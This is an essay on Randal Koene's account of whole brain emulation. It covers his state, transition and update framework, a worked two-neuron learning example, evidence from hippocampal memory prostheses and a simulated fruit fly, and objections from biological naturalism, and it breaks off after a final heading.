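# Randal Koene's State, Transition and Update Account of Brain Emulation, and the Objections from the Brain's Physical Substrate

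## Koene's claim that a mind's functions can run outside the brain

Whole brain emulation, usually called mind uploading in popular writing, is the proposed reconstruction of a particular brain in another medium, such as a computer, in enough detail to reproduce the brain's internal workings as well as its behaviour. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* and of fruit flies, but according to Koene's *From Structure to Self* (2025), the main difficulty is still turning such a map into a working emulation. There is also the philosophical question of whether a mind could exist in anything but a brain.

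Randal Koene, a neuroscientist, thinks a mind's functions can run outside the brain. He proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000. He trained in electrical engineering and information theory at Delft, then in computational neuroscience at McGill University, and later founded Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes research on whole brain emulation. He also took part in the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to Sandberg and Bostrom's report *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), though he has since said that its plan was not concrete enough to be called a roadmap.

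The International Journal of Machine Consciousness published a special issue on mind uploading in June 2012, and Koene's *Fundamentals of Whole Brain Emulation* (2012) was the first of its 17 listed papers. The editors, Ben Goertzel and Matthew Iklé, included both supporters and critics. Hauskeller's *My Brain, my Mind, and I* (2012), listed a few papers after Koene's, argues that there is little reason to expect an exact functional copy of a brain to have similar experiences, or any at all.

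The abstract of Koene's paper gives the aim as re-implementing "functions of a mind in another computational substrate". A substrate is the physical medium that carries out a function, such as neurons or transistors. The copy must be precise enough to predict how the brain's active states would naturally develop, "in as much as the influence of random processes allows". This qualification is sensible because the original brain would not repeat itself exactly either if its random noise were different. The paper then introduces a notation for what has to be copied: the mind's state, the functions that turn one state into the next, and the functions that change those functions.

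### Simulation and emulation

Koene distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, though he admits that the distinction is a choice of terminology. He explained it in an August 2012 interview with Adam Ford, published as *SIM, Emulation, Structure & Function*. To him, a simulation is a general model of how part of a mind could work, a kind of average over many animals or people. An emulation is "a very specific reconstruction of neural circuitry" and has to produce the same activity as a particular circuit in one individual's brain. Koene (2006) gives an example of a simulation from his own work, a program that grew the fibres of two layers of cortex over the first seven days of development. The fibres followed general growth rules and did not reproduce any individual's circuitry.

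In a later paper, *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) define an emulation slightly differently, as a simulation that copies the internal mechanisms of a process and not just a few quantities measurable from outside. They compare two weather models that might give much the same forecast for tomorrow. One extrapolates from the temperature and rainfall of previous days, and the other computes the movement of air. Only the second resembles an emulation. Taken together, the two accounts require an emulation to copy both a particular brain and how it works.

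The 2012 abstract goes further than either. It describes an emulation of a function as "the actual implementation of that function" rather than a possible model of it. This is plainly right for some functions, such as addition, which a pocket calculator actually performs. If storing and recalling a telephone number is a function in the same sense, then a machine that does both has performed that function too. But simulating other processes does not reproduce them, and a simulated fire burns no wood. Much of the dispute over emulation is about whether experience resembles addition or fire in this respect.

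Experience here means phenomenal consciousness. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to taste coffee, beyond being able to name the drink. Brinz (2026), in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, would probably object to Koene's word "actual". Brinz holds that a simulation shares only a mathematical structure with its target, while a duplicate also shares the relevant measurable properties and causal processes. By that standard, an emulation on an ordinary computer would still be a simulation, however faithfully it reproduced the individual.

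### The argument and the word "function"

Koene's position amounts to a short argument:

1. A mind consists of functions that the brain carries out.
2. Another medium can carry out those functions.
3. So a mind is not tied to biology.

The opening premise rests on functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is what it does. On this view, pain is whatever state normally results from bodily damage and causes wincing, complaint and the wish for it to stop. Any medium that does the same therefore has the same mental states. This gives reason to expect multiple realizability, the claim that physically different systems can be in the same mental state, much as a machine built from vacuum tubes and one built from transistors can run the same program. But multiple realizability does not imply functionalism. Someone might accept that pain occurs in humans and in octopuses, whose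 nervous systems differ greatly, and still deny that it could occur in silicon.

How much the argument proves depends on what "mind" covers. If it covers only capacities such as remembering, recognising and planning, few people will object to calling them functions, but the conclusion then applies only to those capacities. If it also includes experience, the argument reaches the conclusion that people hoping to survive as uploads want, but critics deny its opening premise.

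The word "function" also needs care because it has several meanings. It can mean input-output behaviour, which is what a system does in response to what reaches it. It can mean internal causal role, which is the part each inner state plays in producing the next states and eventually the behaviour. It can also mean biological purpose, as when we say that the heart's function is to pump blood.

In the premise that a mind consists of functions, "function" has to mean internal causal role. If it meant input-output behaviour, a program that had learned to imitate someone perfectly from letters and recordings would have that person's mind, and there would be no need to examine the brain. The word must have the same meaning in the premise that these functions can run in another medium, or the argument equivocates. That second premise therefore has to be that transistors can reproduce the causal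 roles found inside the brain. Neither premise uses "function" to mean biological purpose, although researchers usually report the results of brain implant experiments in terms close to that meaning, as scores on a task that the tissue is there to perform.

Koene's practical method nevertheless begins with inputs and outputs. In March 2014 Luke Muehlhauser, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, interviewed him about the assumptions in Sandberg and Bostrom's report. Asked whether science could understand the brain's components well enough, Koene answered, "It's the signals that matter!" His method is to draw a boundary around a piece of brain, treat it as a black box, choose the input and output signals of interest, and work out the function that turns one into the other. Engineers call this system identification. Many small boxes, correctly connected, would reproduce the causal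 organisation of the whole brain. The size of the boxes matters because a single box around the entire brain would preserve the person's behaviour but nothing of what goes on inside.

Choosing which signals to record requires knowing which ones matter. Koene gave the example of an unknown electronic component, for which one would record the voltages that stand for 1s and 0s and ignore the heat. That choice is easy for a chip because its designers know what it is for, but nobody has comparable knowledge of which physical processes matter to experience. Koene raised the problem early, in *Scope and Resolution in Neural Prosthetics* (2006), where he asked whether any substrate can replace neurons if it maintains input-output relations, and what to do about the effects of temperature, oxygen and other chemicals. He left both questions open.

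### Evidence from brain damage and from a memory prosthesis

In the 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, Koene offered two pieces of evidence that functions can move. One was that some patients who lose an ability to brain damage regain it through retraining, because another part of the brain takes it over. Koene called this "some evidence" for a distinction between the brain and the functions of the mind, and added that such recovery is not possible for every mental function.

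A patient's recovery of a lost ability is rather weak evidence for Koene's claim that a mind's functions can run outside the brain. It shows that certain abilities do not depend on certain cells, but the tissue that takes over is also living brain, so the ability has only moved within the same medium. Because the patient has to relearn the ability, the new region may also produce the old behaviour through a different internal process. The input-output behaviour would then be preserved without the same causal roles.

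The other piece of evidence is much more directly relevant. Theodore Berger, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, had been building electronic replacements for part of the hippocampus, the brain region that forms new memories. By 2014 he and his collaborators had tested the approach in rats and monkeys. Signals in the hippocampus pass from an area called CA3 to one called CA1. In the rat experiments, according to *Memory Prosthesis*, the researchers chemically damaged this connection and bridged it with a chip. Some electrodes recorded neural firing, a circuit calculated the firing that should follow, and other electrodes delivered that pattern as electrical stimulation.

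*Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* describes the task, in which each rat had to remember which lever it had pressed. The rat pressed a single lever, poked its nose into a sensor on the opposite wall for between 1 and 30 seconds, and then had to choose the other lever when both appeared. The damaged rats succeeded more than 90% of the time with the chip and less than 50% of the time without it, which is no better than guessing.

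Koene considered this a proof of principle, and as far as function is concerned, it is a fair one. An electronic part took over a transformation that neurons normally perform, and the rest of the brain could use the result. The chip's calculation represented synaptic potentials, the after-effects of a spike, noise, activity below the firing threshold and the threshold itself, but nothing about the cells' metabolism. However, the success was limited to one junction and one kind of memory, and the chip reproduced the relation between incoming and outgoing spikes without rebuilding the circuitry between them.

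In a later human study, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018), Hampson, Song and colleagues used a model of the same CA3-to-CA1 relation to stimulate CA1 while people memorised images. The participants were eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains to diagnose their seizures (Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center, *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds*, 2018). The researchers first recorded each patient's firing patterns during the task and fitted the model to the trials the patient got right. In the first test, patients saw a simple image, waited briefly and picked it out from four or five; stimulation improved performance by 37% over baseline. In the second, they had to recognise photographs seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and stimulation improved performance by 35%.

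*Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a review of this work, reports that patterns from the model significantly outperformed random stimulation of equal strength and frequency, so current alone does not explain the gains. The device was also fitted to the individual, as Koene's definition of emulation requires. Yet the human result supports substrate independence less directly than the rat result does, because the patients' own hippocampus kept working throughout. Robert Hampson, the lead author, described the stimulation "not as a replacement for innate memory function, but as a boost to it". Researchers in the same programme wrote in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (2022) that a true prosthesis would have to replace the output of the hippocampus.

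A follow-up had more mixed results. In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic … of stimulus features and categories*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested fixed stimulation patterns in 14 epilepsy patients. They derived the patterns in advance from each patient's recordings, one for each of five kinds of image (animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles). Out of 67 combinations of patient and category, stimulation with the matching pattern significantly improved recognition in 9 and worsened it in 5. Stimulation with a pattern from the wrong category significantly improved it in 7 and worsened it in 9. Almost all the gains were in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Each comparison had so few trials that its statistical power was about 10%, so the individual results are weak evidence either way. The method is also further from emulation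 than the earlier one, because a stored pattern does not respond to the brain's activity at that moment. A recent review, *Advances in neuroprostheses*, calls memory prostheses "still largely exploratory".

These trials measured lever presses and recognition scores, so they provide little evidence about conscious experience. Even if a patient with a full hippocampal replacement reported that remembering felt exactly as it used to, the billions of living neurons in the rest of the brain might be producing all of the experience, with the chip only supplying them with signals. A functionalist would predict that report, and so would a biological naturalist, someone who holds that consciousness depends on properties of living organisms and not on computation alone. Nothing in the 2014 interview contradicts this. Muehlhauser defined a successful emulation at the outset as one that could fill the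 original person's social role, in order to leave consciousness and personal identity aside.

### How far Koene defends the philosophy himself

Koene states his philosophical position clearly but offers rather little argument for it. Mind Matters' *Claim: Yes, you can upload your brain* (2018), an article unsympathetic to uploading, quotes him as saying that for most scientists the mind and conscious awareness are by default "an emergent consequence of the operations carried out by the biological machinery". That may well be the majority view, but emulation also requires that the same operations would produce experience in another material, and one can accept the first claim without the second. Koene acknowledged this further assumption when Muehlhauser asked whether he accepted physicalism, the view that everything about the mind is physical. He agreed, but added that he was "assuming that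 mind function can take place on different functional substrates".

In the same interview, Koene did answer one objection that mentions consciousness. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis had said that the most important features of consciousness come from unpredictable, nonlinear interactions among billions of cells, so no computer could reproduce them. Koene replied that Nicolelis had shown no evidence for this, and asked how he could know whether it matters if the interacting parts are biological cells or components of an emulation. The reply is reasonable as a demand for evidence, but it puts the burden of proof on the critic, who could ask Koene the same question.

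In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2015) say that emulation rests on a "functional theory of brain and mind", under which a software simulation should suffice, but they do not defend the theory. Their subject is personal identity. They argue that replacing neurons one by one and scanning a preserved brain to build a copy either both preserve the person or both fail to. A reader could accept this argument and still doubt that uploads feel anything.

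Linssen and Koene make the claim most explicitly in their 2025 paper. They write that a simulated brain "would experience sensations" and would have self-awareness and a sense of identity. They acknowledge continuing debates about consciousness, but leave the counterarguments outside the paper's scope and take the feasibility of emulation as an axiom. To judge a finished emulation, they propose a large battery of tests, from the timing of neural spikes to vocabulary and personal memories, and they call even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient.

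Koene came closest to setting out his premises in a talk, *From Structure to Self*, at a workshop in Stockholm in January 2025. In the abstract, he names two assumptions behind whole brain emulation. The first, scale separation, is that one can describe a brain at one level of detail without tracking everything below it. The second, psychological causal continuity, is that the emulation's mental life must follow causally from the original person's, as today's memories and intentions follow from yesterday's. Koene says that these assumptions "align broadly with functionalist perspectives", and he draws on the philosophers Derek Parfit, who wrote on personal identity, and Thomas Metzinger, who wrote on the sense of self. He also says that the tests for a successful emulation themselves depend on assumptions about the philosophy of mind. The website of the Carboncopies foundation lists replies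 to some familiar objections, including posts on simulated fire and on the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment against the idea that running a program is enough for understanding. These replies are the foundation's and do not come from Koene's own papers.

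## What an emulation must copy: state, transition and update

Koene claims that a mind's functions can run in another medium, but that claim doesn't specify what an engineer would have to copy. In *Fundamentals of Whole Brain Emulation*, he names three parts: state, transition functions and update functions. All three need values that agree with measurements of the biological brain.

The state is the values, at one moment, of everything in the brain that the emulation represents as changing, such as the voltage across each neuron's membrane. The abstract describes the functions in words only. The notation below is not Koene's, but it follows his wording:

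s(t+1) = T(s(t), input)

T′ = U(T, s)

Here s(t) is the state at step t. The transition function T gives the next state, and the update function U changes T itself, as in learning. The resulting function, T′, applies from the next step on.

### A neuron that learns and a copy that cannot

Suppose neuron A sends signals to neuron B through one synapse, whose strength is called its weight, w. A fires at every step, and this is B's input. At each step, B's voltage becomes half its old value plus w. If the result is 1 or more, B fires and its voltage resets to 0. The voltage starts at 0 and the weight at 0.6.

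The state here is B's voltage and whether B has just fired. The transition function is the rule about halving, adding w and firing at 1. The update function adds 0.1 to w each time B fires, up to a limit of 1.0. The table compares this neuron with a copy that starts with the same voltage and weight but has no update function, so its weight stays at 0.6. The table shows voltages before any reset.

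| Step | Weight, original | Voltage, original | Original fires | Voltage, frozen copy | Copy fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | | 0.60 | |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.90 | | 0.90 | |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.05 | yes | 1.05 | yes |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.70 | | 0.60 | |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.05 | yes | 0.90 | |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.80 | | 1.05 | yes |
| 7 | 0.8 | 1.20 | yes | 0.60 | |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.90 | | 0.90 | |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1.35 | yes | 1.05 | yes |
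| 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 | yes | 0.60 | |
| 11 | 1.0 | 1.00 | yes | 0.90 | |
| 12 | 1.0 | 1.00 | yes | 1.05 | yes |

The frozen copy produces the same spikes as the original through step 4, so someone who recorded only spikes would first notice a difference at step 5. But the voltages already differ at step 4, and the weights have differed since B first fired. By the end, the original fires at every step and the copy fires at every third step.

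An error in the starting state does much less damage. If a copy has the right update function but starts with a voltage of 0.5, it fires at steps 2, 4, 6 and 8, and at every step after that. It runs one step ahead of the original at first, but from step 9 on the two are indistinguishable. Koene expects something similar of real brains. In Muehlhauser's interview, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he agreed that an emulation probably does not need to capture the brain's momentary activity as such. This fits with people waking from general anaesthesia with their memories intact. He added that researchers may still have to record activity to learn how the parts respond, and so find the transition function.

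The line between state and transition function is partly a convention. Because the synaptic weight also changes, one could count it as part of the state and write a single fixed rule for voltage and weight together, which would produce the same spikes. The distinction is still useful because voltage and weight require different measurements. A neuron's voltage changes within milliseconds and leaves no lasting trace, whereas the strength of a synapse can persist for years and may be at least partly visible in the anatomy.

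### When a copy counts as accurate

Koene requires an emulation to predict the brain's activity only as far as random processes allow. In the two-neuron example nothing is random, so a good copy should reproduce every spike. Real synapses sometimes fail to transmit a signal. Suppose A's signal fails by chance at step 2. B then first fires at step 5 instead of step 3, and because its learning depends on its firing, the weight also grows later. If a test required an identical sequence of spikes, the original neuron would fail it when compared with itself on another day.

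Sandberg and Bostrom's definition allows an emulation to diverge from the original because of noise or chaos (the growth of tiny differences into large ones), provided that it behaves as the original might have done under the same disturbances. So the two must be compared by their patterns of activity. Linssen and Koene list many measurable patterns, including overall firing rates, the intervals between spikes, correlations between neurons, repeating sequences, synchrony and responses to outside stimuli.

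The intervals would be a good test for neuron B. They shrink from two steps to one in the original as the synapse strengthens but stay at three in the frozen copy, and an occasional failed signal would not hide this difference. The average firing rate alone would be a poor test, because the original fires at 7 of the 12 steps, and a device that fired at random 7 times in 12 would match that rate without otherwise resembling B. Partly for this reason, Linssen and Koene want a battery of tests, and they judge the results by how closely they match the individual's, not by how high the scores are. If the original person has dyslexia, the emulation should have it too.

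Because the account allows for randomness, someone whose emulation behaves wrongly could always blame noise when the real cause is a mechanism that the model leaves out. The natural remedy is to measure how much the original's behavior varies when the same situation is repeated, and to require that the copy differ from the original by no more than that. For a whole person, researchers would have to take these measurements before scanning, because the most developed scanning method cuts the brain into thin slices. The tests would also have to run long enough for learning to affect behavior, because the frozen copy would pass a four-step test of neuron B.

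### How much detail to copy

This leaves open which quantities belong in the state and how finely to measure them. In his abstract, Koene proposes to find the limits through constraints specific to a brain region and a task, and through measurements in living brains. The required resolution may well differ between parts of the brain. For example, a circuit that locates sounds has to compare their arrival at the two ears to within a small fraction of a millisecond, but a model of hunger does not need such precision.

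Koene's *Toward Tractable AGI* (2012) adds detail to his black-box method. Each box has a state, and the researcher looks for the transfer function that describes how the box updates that state and generates its output. Theodore Berger's group did this for the hippocampal chip. They expressed the output as a Volterra series, a sum in which one term weights each past input separately, the next weights pairs of past inputs, and so on. They fitted these weights to recorded spikes.

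Koene starts with spikes as the signal to model. Neural tissue may also respond to electric currents, temperature, pressure, sound and electromagnetic fields, but he argues that most of these effects are lost in noise and that spikes carry the dominant information. The senses send trains of spikes to the brain, and the brain uses spikes to control muscles. Learning also depends on the order and timing of spikes on either side of a synapse. He therefore assumes at first that a model is a good emulation if it predicts spikes within an acceptable error. He lists testing this assumption among the challenges, since neurons may influence each other without spiking and the states of other cells, such as glia, may matter too. Spikes are also not the right signal for every animal. Koene told Muehlhauser that the neurons of *C. elegans* do not spike, which is one reason he preferred the fruit fly as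 a test case.

Koene would treat a whole brain as many small connected boxes, which might be neurons or short segments of neurons. He would use electron microscopy to trace the connections between them, and record enough input and output at each box to fit its function.

With too few recordings, several different functions will fit. In the two-neuron example, any frozen weight between about 0.58 and 0.66 makes B fire at steps 3, 6, 9 and 12, so an observer cannot tell B's weight from these spikes. An experimenter who can control A can narrow the range by making A skip its second spike, because B then fires at step 4 if its weight is 0.65 but not if it is 0.6. Koene makes the same distinction between a black box, which one can only observe, and a grey box, which one can also stimulate. Being able to stimulate neurons is a strong reason for working with living brains. Electron microscopy of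 dead tissue shows where the synapses are, but many of the numbers in a model correspond to no visible feature, and Koene notes that most of the mechanisms behind memory are invisible in such a snapshot. The update function is therefore probably the hardest of the three to recover from a scan.

All of this relies on Koene's assumption of scale separation, that one level of description is enough. The example makes this assumption by using one number for B's voltage and leaving out the ions that produce it. Asked in 2014 whether he accepted the assumption, Koene answered "Yes-ish". He stressed that he had only a hunch that most of the data would come from one level and that researchers would need to go deeper in some places. He thought they would probably have to map individual synapses and record a great deal of electrical activity, but were less likely to need to map every protein in the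 brain. He was optimistic partly because bursts of spikes and redundant groups of neurons make the brain's activity more predictable, which lets its regions communicate reliably. If signals have to survive the brain's own noise, their finest details probably matter little to the region that receives them.

That is a good argument about communication between brain regions, but a weaker one about experience, because biological naturalists doubt that experience depends only on such signals. Koene wrote in 2025 that the resolution an emulation needs depends on its goal, and a task can show only which details matter to performance on that task.

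### Time steps and rounding

A computer can simulate the brain incorrectly even when the description it runs is correct. Neurons change continuously, but a digital computer has to update their state in separate time steps. Linssen and Koene, citing the 2012 paper, point out that the state is typically well defined only before and after each step. If the steps are too long, simulated neurons can fire in unison when real ones would not, because spikes at slightly different times end up in the same step. This false synchrony gradually disappears as the steps get shorter, so modellers can check for it by running the model again with a shorter step, although halving the step roughly doubles the computation.

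Computers also store numbers with limited precision. The usual format has 64 bits, but some models use 8 bits or even fewer for each value because they have so many synapses to store. Rounding can matter even in simple cases. Suppose a computer runs the two-neuron example in 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 to the weight each time. It cannot represent 0.1 exactly in binary, so after four increases the weight is 0.9999999999999999 instead of 1. As a result, B does not fire at step 10, though it fires at every step from 11 on. A sensible statistical test would ignore this single missing spike. Analogue hardware avoids this kind of rounding but has electrical noise and components that vary.

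Errors in the wiring map could be more serious. Linssen and Koene mention a reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's brain in which manual checking suggested that the map was missing some synapses. If synapses store memories, similar omissions in a human scan could erase or distort some of the person's memories. Linssen and Koene conclude that nobody can say in advance whether extra computing power would be better used for numbers with more digits, shorter time steps or more detailed neuron models, and they would decide by testing.

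### The fruit fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. Andregg (2026), the company's chief executive, called the fly "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), claims less and gives enough detail to identify the system's states, transitions and updates.

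Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) had already described the brain model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It represents about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections from the wiring map of an adult fly. Every neuron follows the "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule, and neuron B follows a simplified version of it. The voltage leaks away, incoming signals add to it, and the neuron fires and resets when the voltage reaches a threshold. So the brain's state consists mainly of the neurons' voltages. Its transition function combines that rule with the wiring and with a weight and sign for each connection. The weight is based on the number of synapses, and the sign makes the connection excitatory or inhibitory. The researchers inferred the signs from the neurotransmitter that each neuron probably uses.

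Eon connected this model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program reads a few of the descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into instructions such as "walk forward" or "groom". The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats. Eon concedes that the 15-millisecond interval may be too long for some behaviours.

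Much of the transition from brain activity to movement in Eon's system is not copied from a fly's nervous system. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and about 15,000 more in its nerve cord turn their commands into leg movements, according to the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Eon's system has no nerve cord, so controllers trained to imitate flies move the legs, and Eon's team chose the links between brain and body partly by hand. The essay points out that a script with three rules (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video.

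The model has no update function. Andregg said that it lacks "any kind of plasticity rules" and that the fly cannot form long-term memories. In the notation above, T′ always equals T, as in the frozen copy of neuron B. This hardly matters in a short video of feeding and grooming, which flies do not have to learn. Over a longer period, the model would fail to match a living fly, which changes with experience. Eon also says that hormonal changes and internal states, such as hunger and arousal, are largely missing. These are mostly gaps in the state, and they would show up sooner, since a real fly that has just eaten responds differently to the next drop of sugar.

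Andregg also reported "91% behavior accuracy", but his announcement does not explain how it was measured. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that behaviour is the wrong measure, because the body model is so capable that even a random signal could produce what looks like a fly's behaviour. The foundation would instead compare activity inside the model with activity in living flies, such as the signals of the fly's internal compass, and would check whether the model carries an individual's memories or synaptic weights. Eon's model meets these criteria only to a small extent. Its wiring comes from a real brain, but synapse counts do not show how strong experience had made each synapse.

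The criticism of the word "upload" is fair, but the model by Shiu and colleagues is still an achievement. It could predict which neurons respond to taste or touch from little more than the wiring. This is some evidence for scale separation in the feeding and grooming circuits, because the model leaves out the neurons' shapes and most of their chemistry. Eon itself warns that the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

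A newer map may fill one of the gaps. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, announced a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Hobbyists soon had virtual flies playing video games, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could inspect lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. He concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. In 2014 Koene had guessed that a first draft of a fly emulation was at least 15 to 17 years away, or 2029 to 2031 at the earliest.

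## The objection that consciousness depends on living tissue

If the state, transition function and update function of a brain emulation all agreed with measurements of the original human brain, a biological naturalist would still doubt that the emulation felt anything. The philosopher John Searle, who introduced the term "biological naturalism", held that conscious states are higher-level, irreducible properties of the brain's biology. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), uses the term slightly differently, for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Bacteria, for example, might feel nothing. Seth does not insist that life must be based on carbon.

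The view has a weak and a strong form, which conflict with different premises of Koene's argument. According to the weak form, experience depends on what the brain does, but only living matter can do it. Seth's examples of functions that might resist copying include electromagnetic fields, the fine timing of signals and processes that vary continuously. Someone who holds this form can agree with Koene that a mind consists of functions, and denies only that another medium can carry them out. According to the strong form, which contradicts Koene's opening premise, the living material itself matters, so even a complete list of the brain's functions would leave out something that experience needs.

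Seth leans towards the strong form, though he calls his case "not watertight". He also describes a version that still calls experience a function. Digestion is a function, but nothing counts as digestion without real food. If experience were a function of this kind, Koene's opening premise would be true, but his second premise, that another medium can carry out the same functions, would be false by definition.

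Seth's positive argument starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by guessing the causes of its sensory signals and correcting wrong guesses. Some guesses concern the body's internal state, such as its blood pressure, and serve mainly to keep that state within safe limits. Seth thinks that emotions and moods depend on this regulation, which would explain why they feel good or bad. He then traces this regulation down to single cells, which continually rebuild their own parts, and suggests that experience depends on the whole process of staying alive.

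This plausibly explains why animals have the feelings they do, but it is much less clear why a system that regulated a body in the same way should feel nothing just because its parts did not rebuild themselves. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner calls the view indispensable to a balanced science of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Seth also points out that every known conscious system is alive. But they all have nervous systems too, so this does not show whether consciousness depends on being alive or on how the nervous system is organised.

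Ned Block, a philosopher at New York University, raises a related doubt in "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" He distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, the mechanism that fills it. The role of fragility, for instance, is to make a thing break when something hits it, and its realizer in a wine glass is the structure of the glass. Block thinks functionalists are too quick to assume that only the role matters to experience. His distinction means that having the same role might not be enough, though it does not show that silicon is the wrong realizer.

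### Simulated fire

The best-known argument for biological naturalism is an analogy with fire. A simulated fire burns no wood, so a simulated brain should produce no experience. The principle behind this, as Seth states it, is that a simulation of something is guaranteed to be the real thing only if computation is sufficient for that thing. A commenter in *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives an example where it is sufficient: someone who emulates an old Atari console can really play its games. The analogy assumes that experience is like fire, so it illustrates the naturalist's view but doesn't support it.

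Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to make the question more precise by separating four relations:

- A machine *externally simulates* a brain if an observer interprets its states as standing for the brain's, as a meteorologist reads the numbers in a climate model as pressures and temperatures.
- It *implements* a computation if its physical states follow one another as the computation requires. This has to hold for all the relevant inputs and disturbances, so matching one recorded run is not enough.
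- It *intrinsically realizes* the computation if those states are also real divisions within the machine, which affect what it does next, and not groupings that an observer chose.
- It *duplicates* the brain if it also has the same physical constitution.

They illustrate realization with a device that stores two bits, x and y, and receives an input bit at each step. The new x is the old y. The new y is 1 if the old x differs from the input, and 0 otherwise. The device outputs x. A lookup table that listed the correct output for every possible history of inputs would produce the same outputs. But if y is set to 1 inside the device, the output one step later is 1. The table has no part that corresponds to y, so it does not realize the device's structure. Two memory cells that follow the same rule do realize it, whatever they are made of.

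Kanai and Ma's main result is that if experience depends only on a system's intrinsic causal and computational organisation, then an emulation with the same organisation as a brain has the same experience. They admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions, and they do not try to prove that experience depends only on such organisation. They do show that it is not enough to object that "it is only a simulation", and that a critic has to say which structure is missing and why experience needs it.

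Seth can meet the first half of that demand, since he names metabolism and self-maintenance. Lerchner (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives an answer that does not rely on biology. He argues that manipulating symbols can never produce experience, and that if an artificial system were conscious, it would be because of its physical constitution, not its program. A critic of emulation therefore does not have to be a biological naturalist.

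The Carboncopies foundation is more confident than Kanai and Ma. In *How a Simulation of a Person's Mind Can Still Think, Feel, and be Conscious*, it points out that a simulation can have effects outside a computer's memory. One could equip a simulated fire with acid to damage real wood, or with an infrared lamp to give off heat. Likewise, if consciousness is an arrangement of electrical spikes, transistors could produce the same arrangement.

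The acid example supports the naturalist's view. The wood is damaged because somebody added a real corrosive, and a naturalist would say that a simulated brain also needs a real addition, namely living tissue. The foundation openly assumes that consciousness is an arrangement of spikes, which naturalists deny. The assumption also does not fit most emulations, because an ordinary computer stores numbers that represent spikes, and its transistors do not switch in the pattern in which the neurons fire. The foundation's claim that a computer can really recognise faces is stronger, but a system can have that capacity without having experience.

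### Metabolism

Neurons also take in fuel, repair themselves and replace their own molecules. In Koene's terms, this gives the naturalist a dilemma. If this metabolism affects how the brain's states develop, it belongs in the transition or update function, and an emulation that omits it is inaccurate. If it has no such effect, an emulation without it will behave just as the person would, even describing the taste of coffee in the same words.

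Metabolism does have some effects of this kind. Seth cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels, according to which some spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. These spikes have a metabolic cause, but they can affect other neurons like any other spike.

The two-neuron example can easily include metabolism. Suppose neuron B has an energy reserve that starts at its maximum of 2 units. B gains half a unit at the beginning of each step, spends 1 unit on each spike and cannot fire with less than 1. For the first 11 steps it fires exactly as before. At step 12 it has only half a unit and stays silent, and from then on it fires at every second step instead of every step. An emulation that ignored energy would get these later spikes wrong. A modeller would correct it by adding one number to the state and a rule for updating that number.

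Other effects would be harder to include. Nitric oxide carries signals between neurons and passes freely through cell membranes. The philosopher Rosa Cao, whose work Seth discusses, argues that a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an infeasible number of locations. An emulation of the whole brain would similarly have to track its concentration throughout the tissue, which might take an enormous amount of computation. This supports the weak form of biological naturalism, because it suggests that the necessary functions may be too difficult to reproduce, but it does not show that nitric oxide itself is necessary for experience.

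The naturalist's best answer to the dilemma is that representing metabolism is not metabolising. B's energy reserve is only a number, so lowering it uses up no sugar, and nothing dies if it reaches zero. A real neuron falls apart unless it keeps obtaining fuel. Seth compares computers to factories, which produce other things but not themselves.

This answer is consistent, but it requires the naturalist to accept that an emulation could report every experience the original person would report without having any of them. Calculation would produce the reports that experience would produce in the original, and no conversation could reveal the difference.

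Experiments on living brains may not settle the matter either. Seth mentions the biochemist Nick Lane's proposal that anaesthetics work by disrupting processes in mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. If Lane is right, metabolism and consciousness are closely linked. But a functionalist could accept this, because neurons whose energy supply fails also signal differently. To separate the two views, an experimenter would have to change a person's metabolism while leaving all the signalling intact, but then the person's report would not change either. So the two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether experience depends on the role metabolism plays or on the chemistry itself.

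### Continuous processes and inseparable levels

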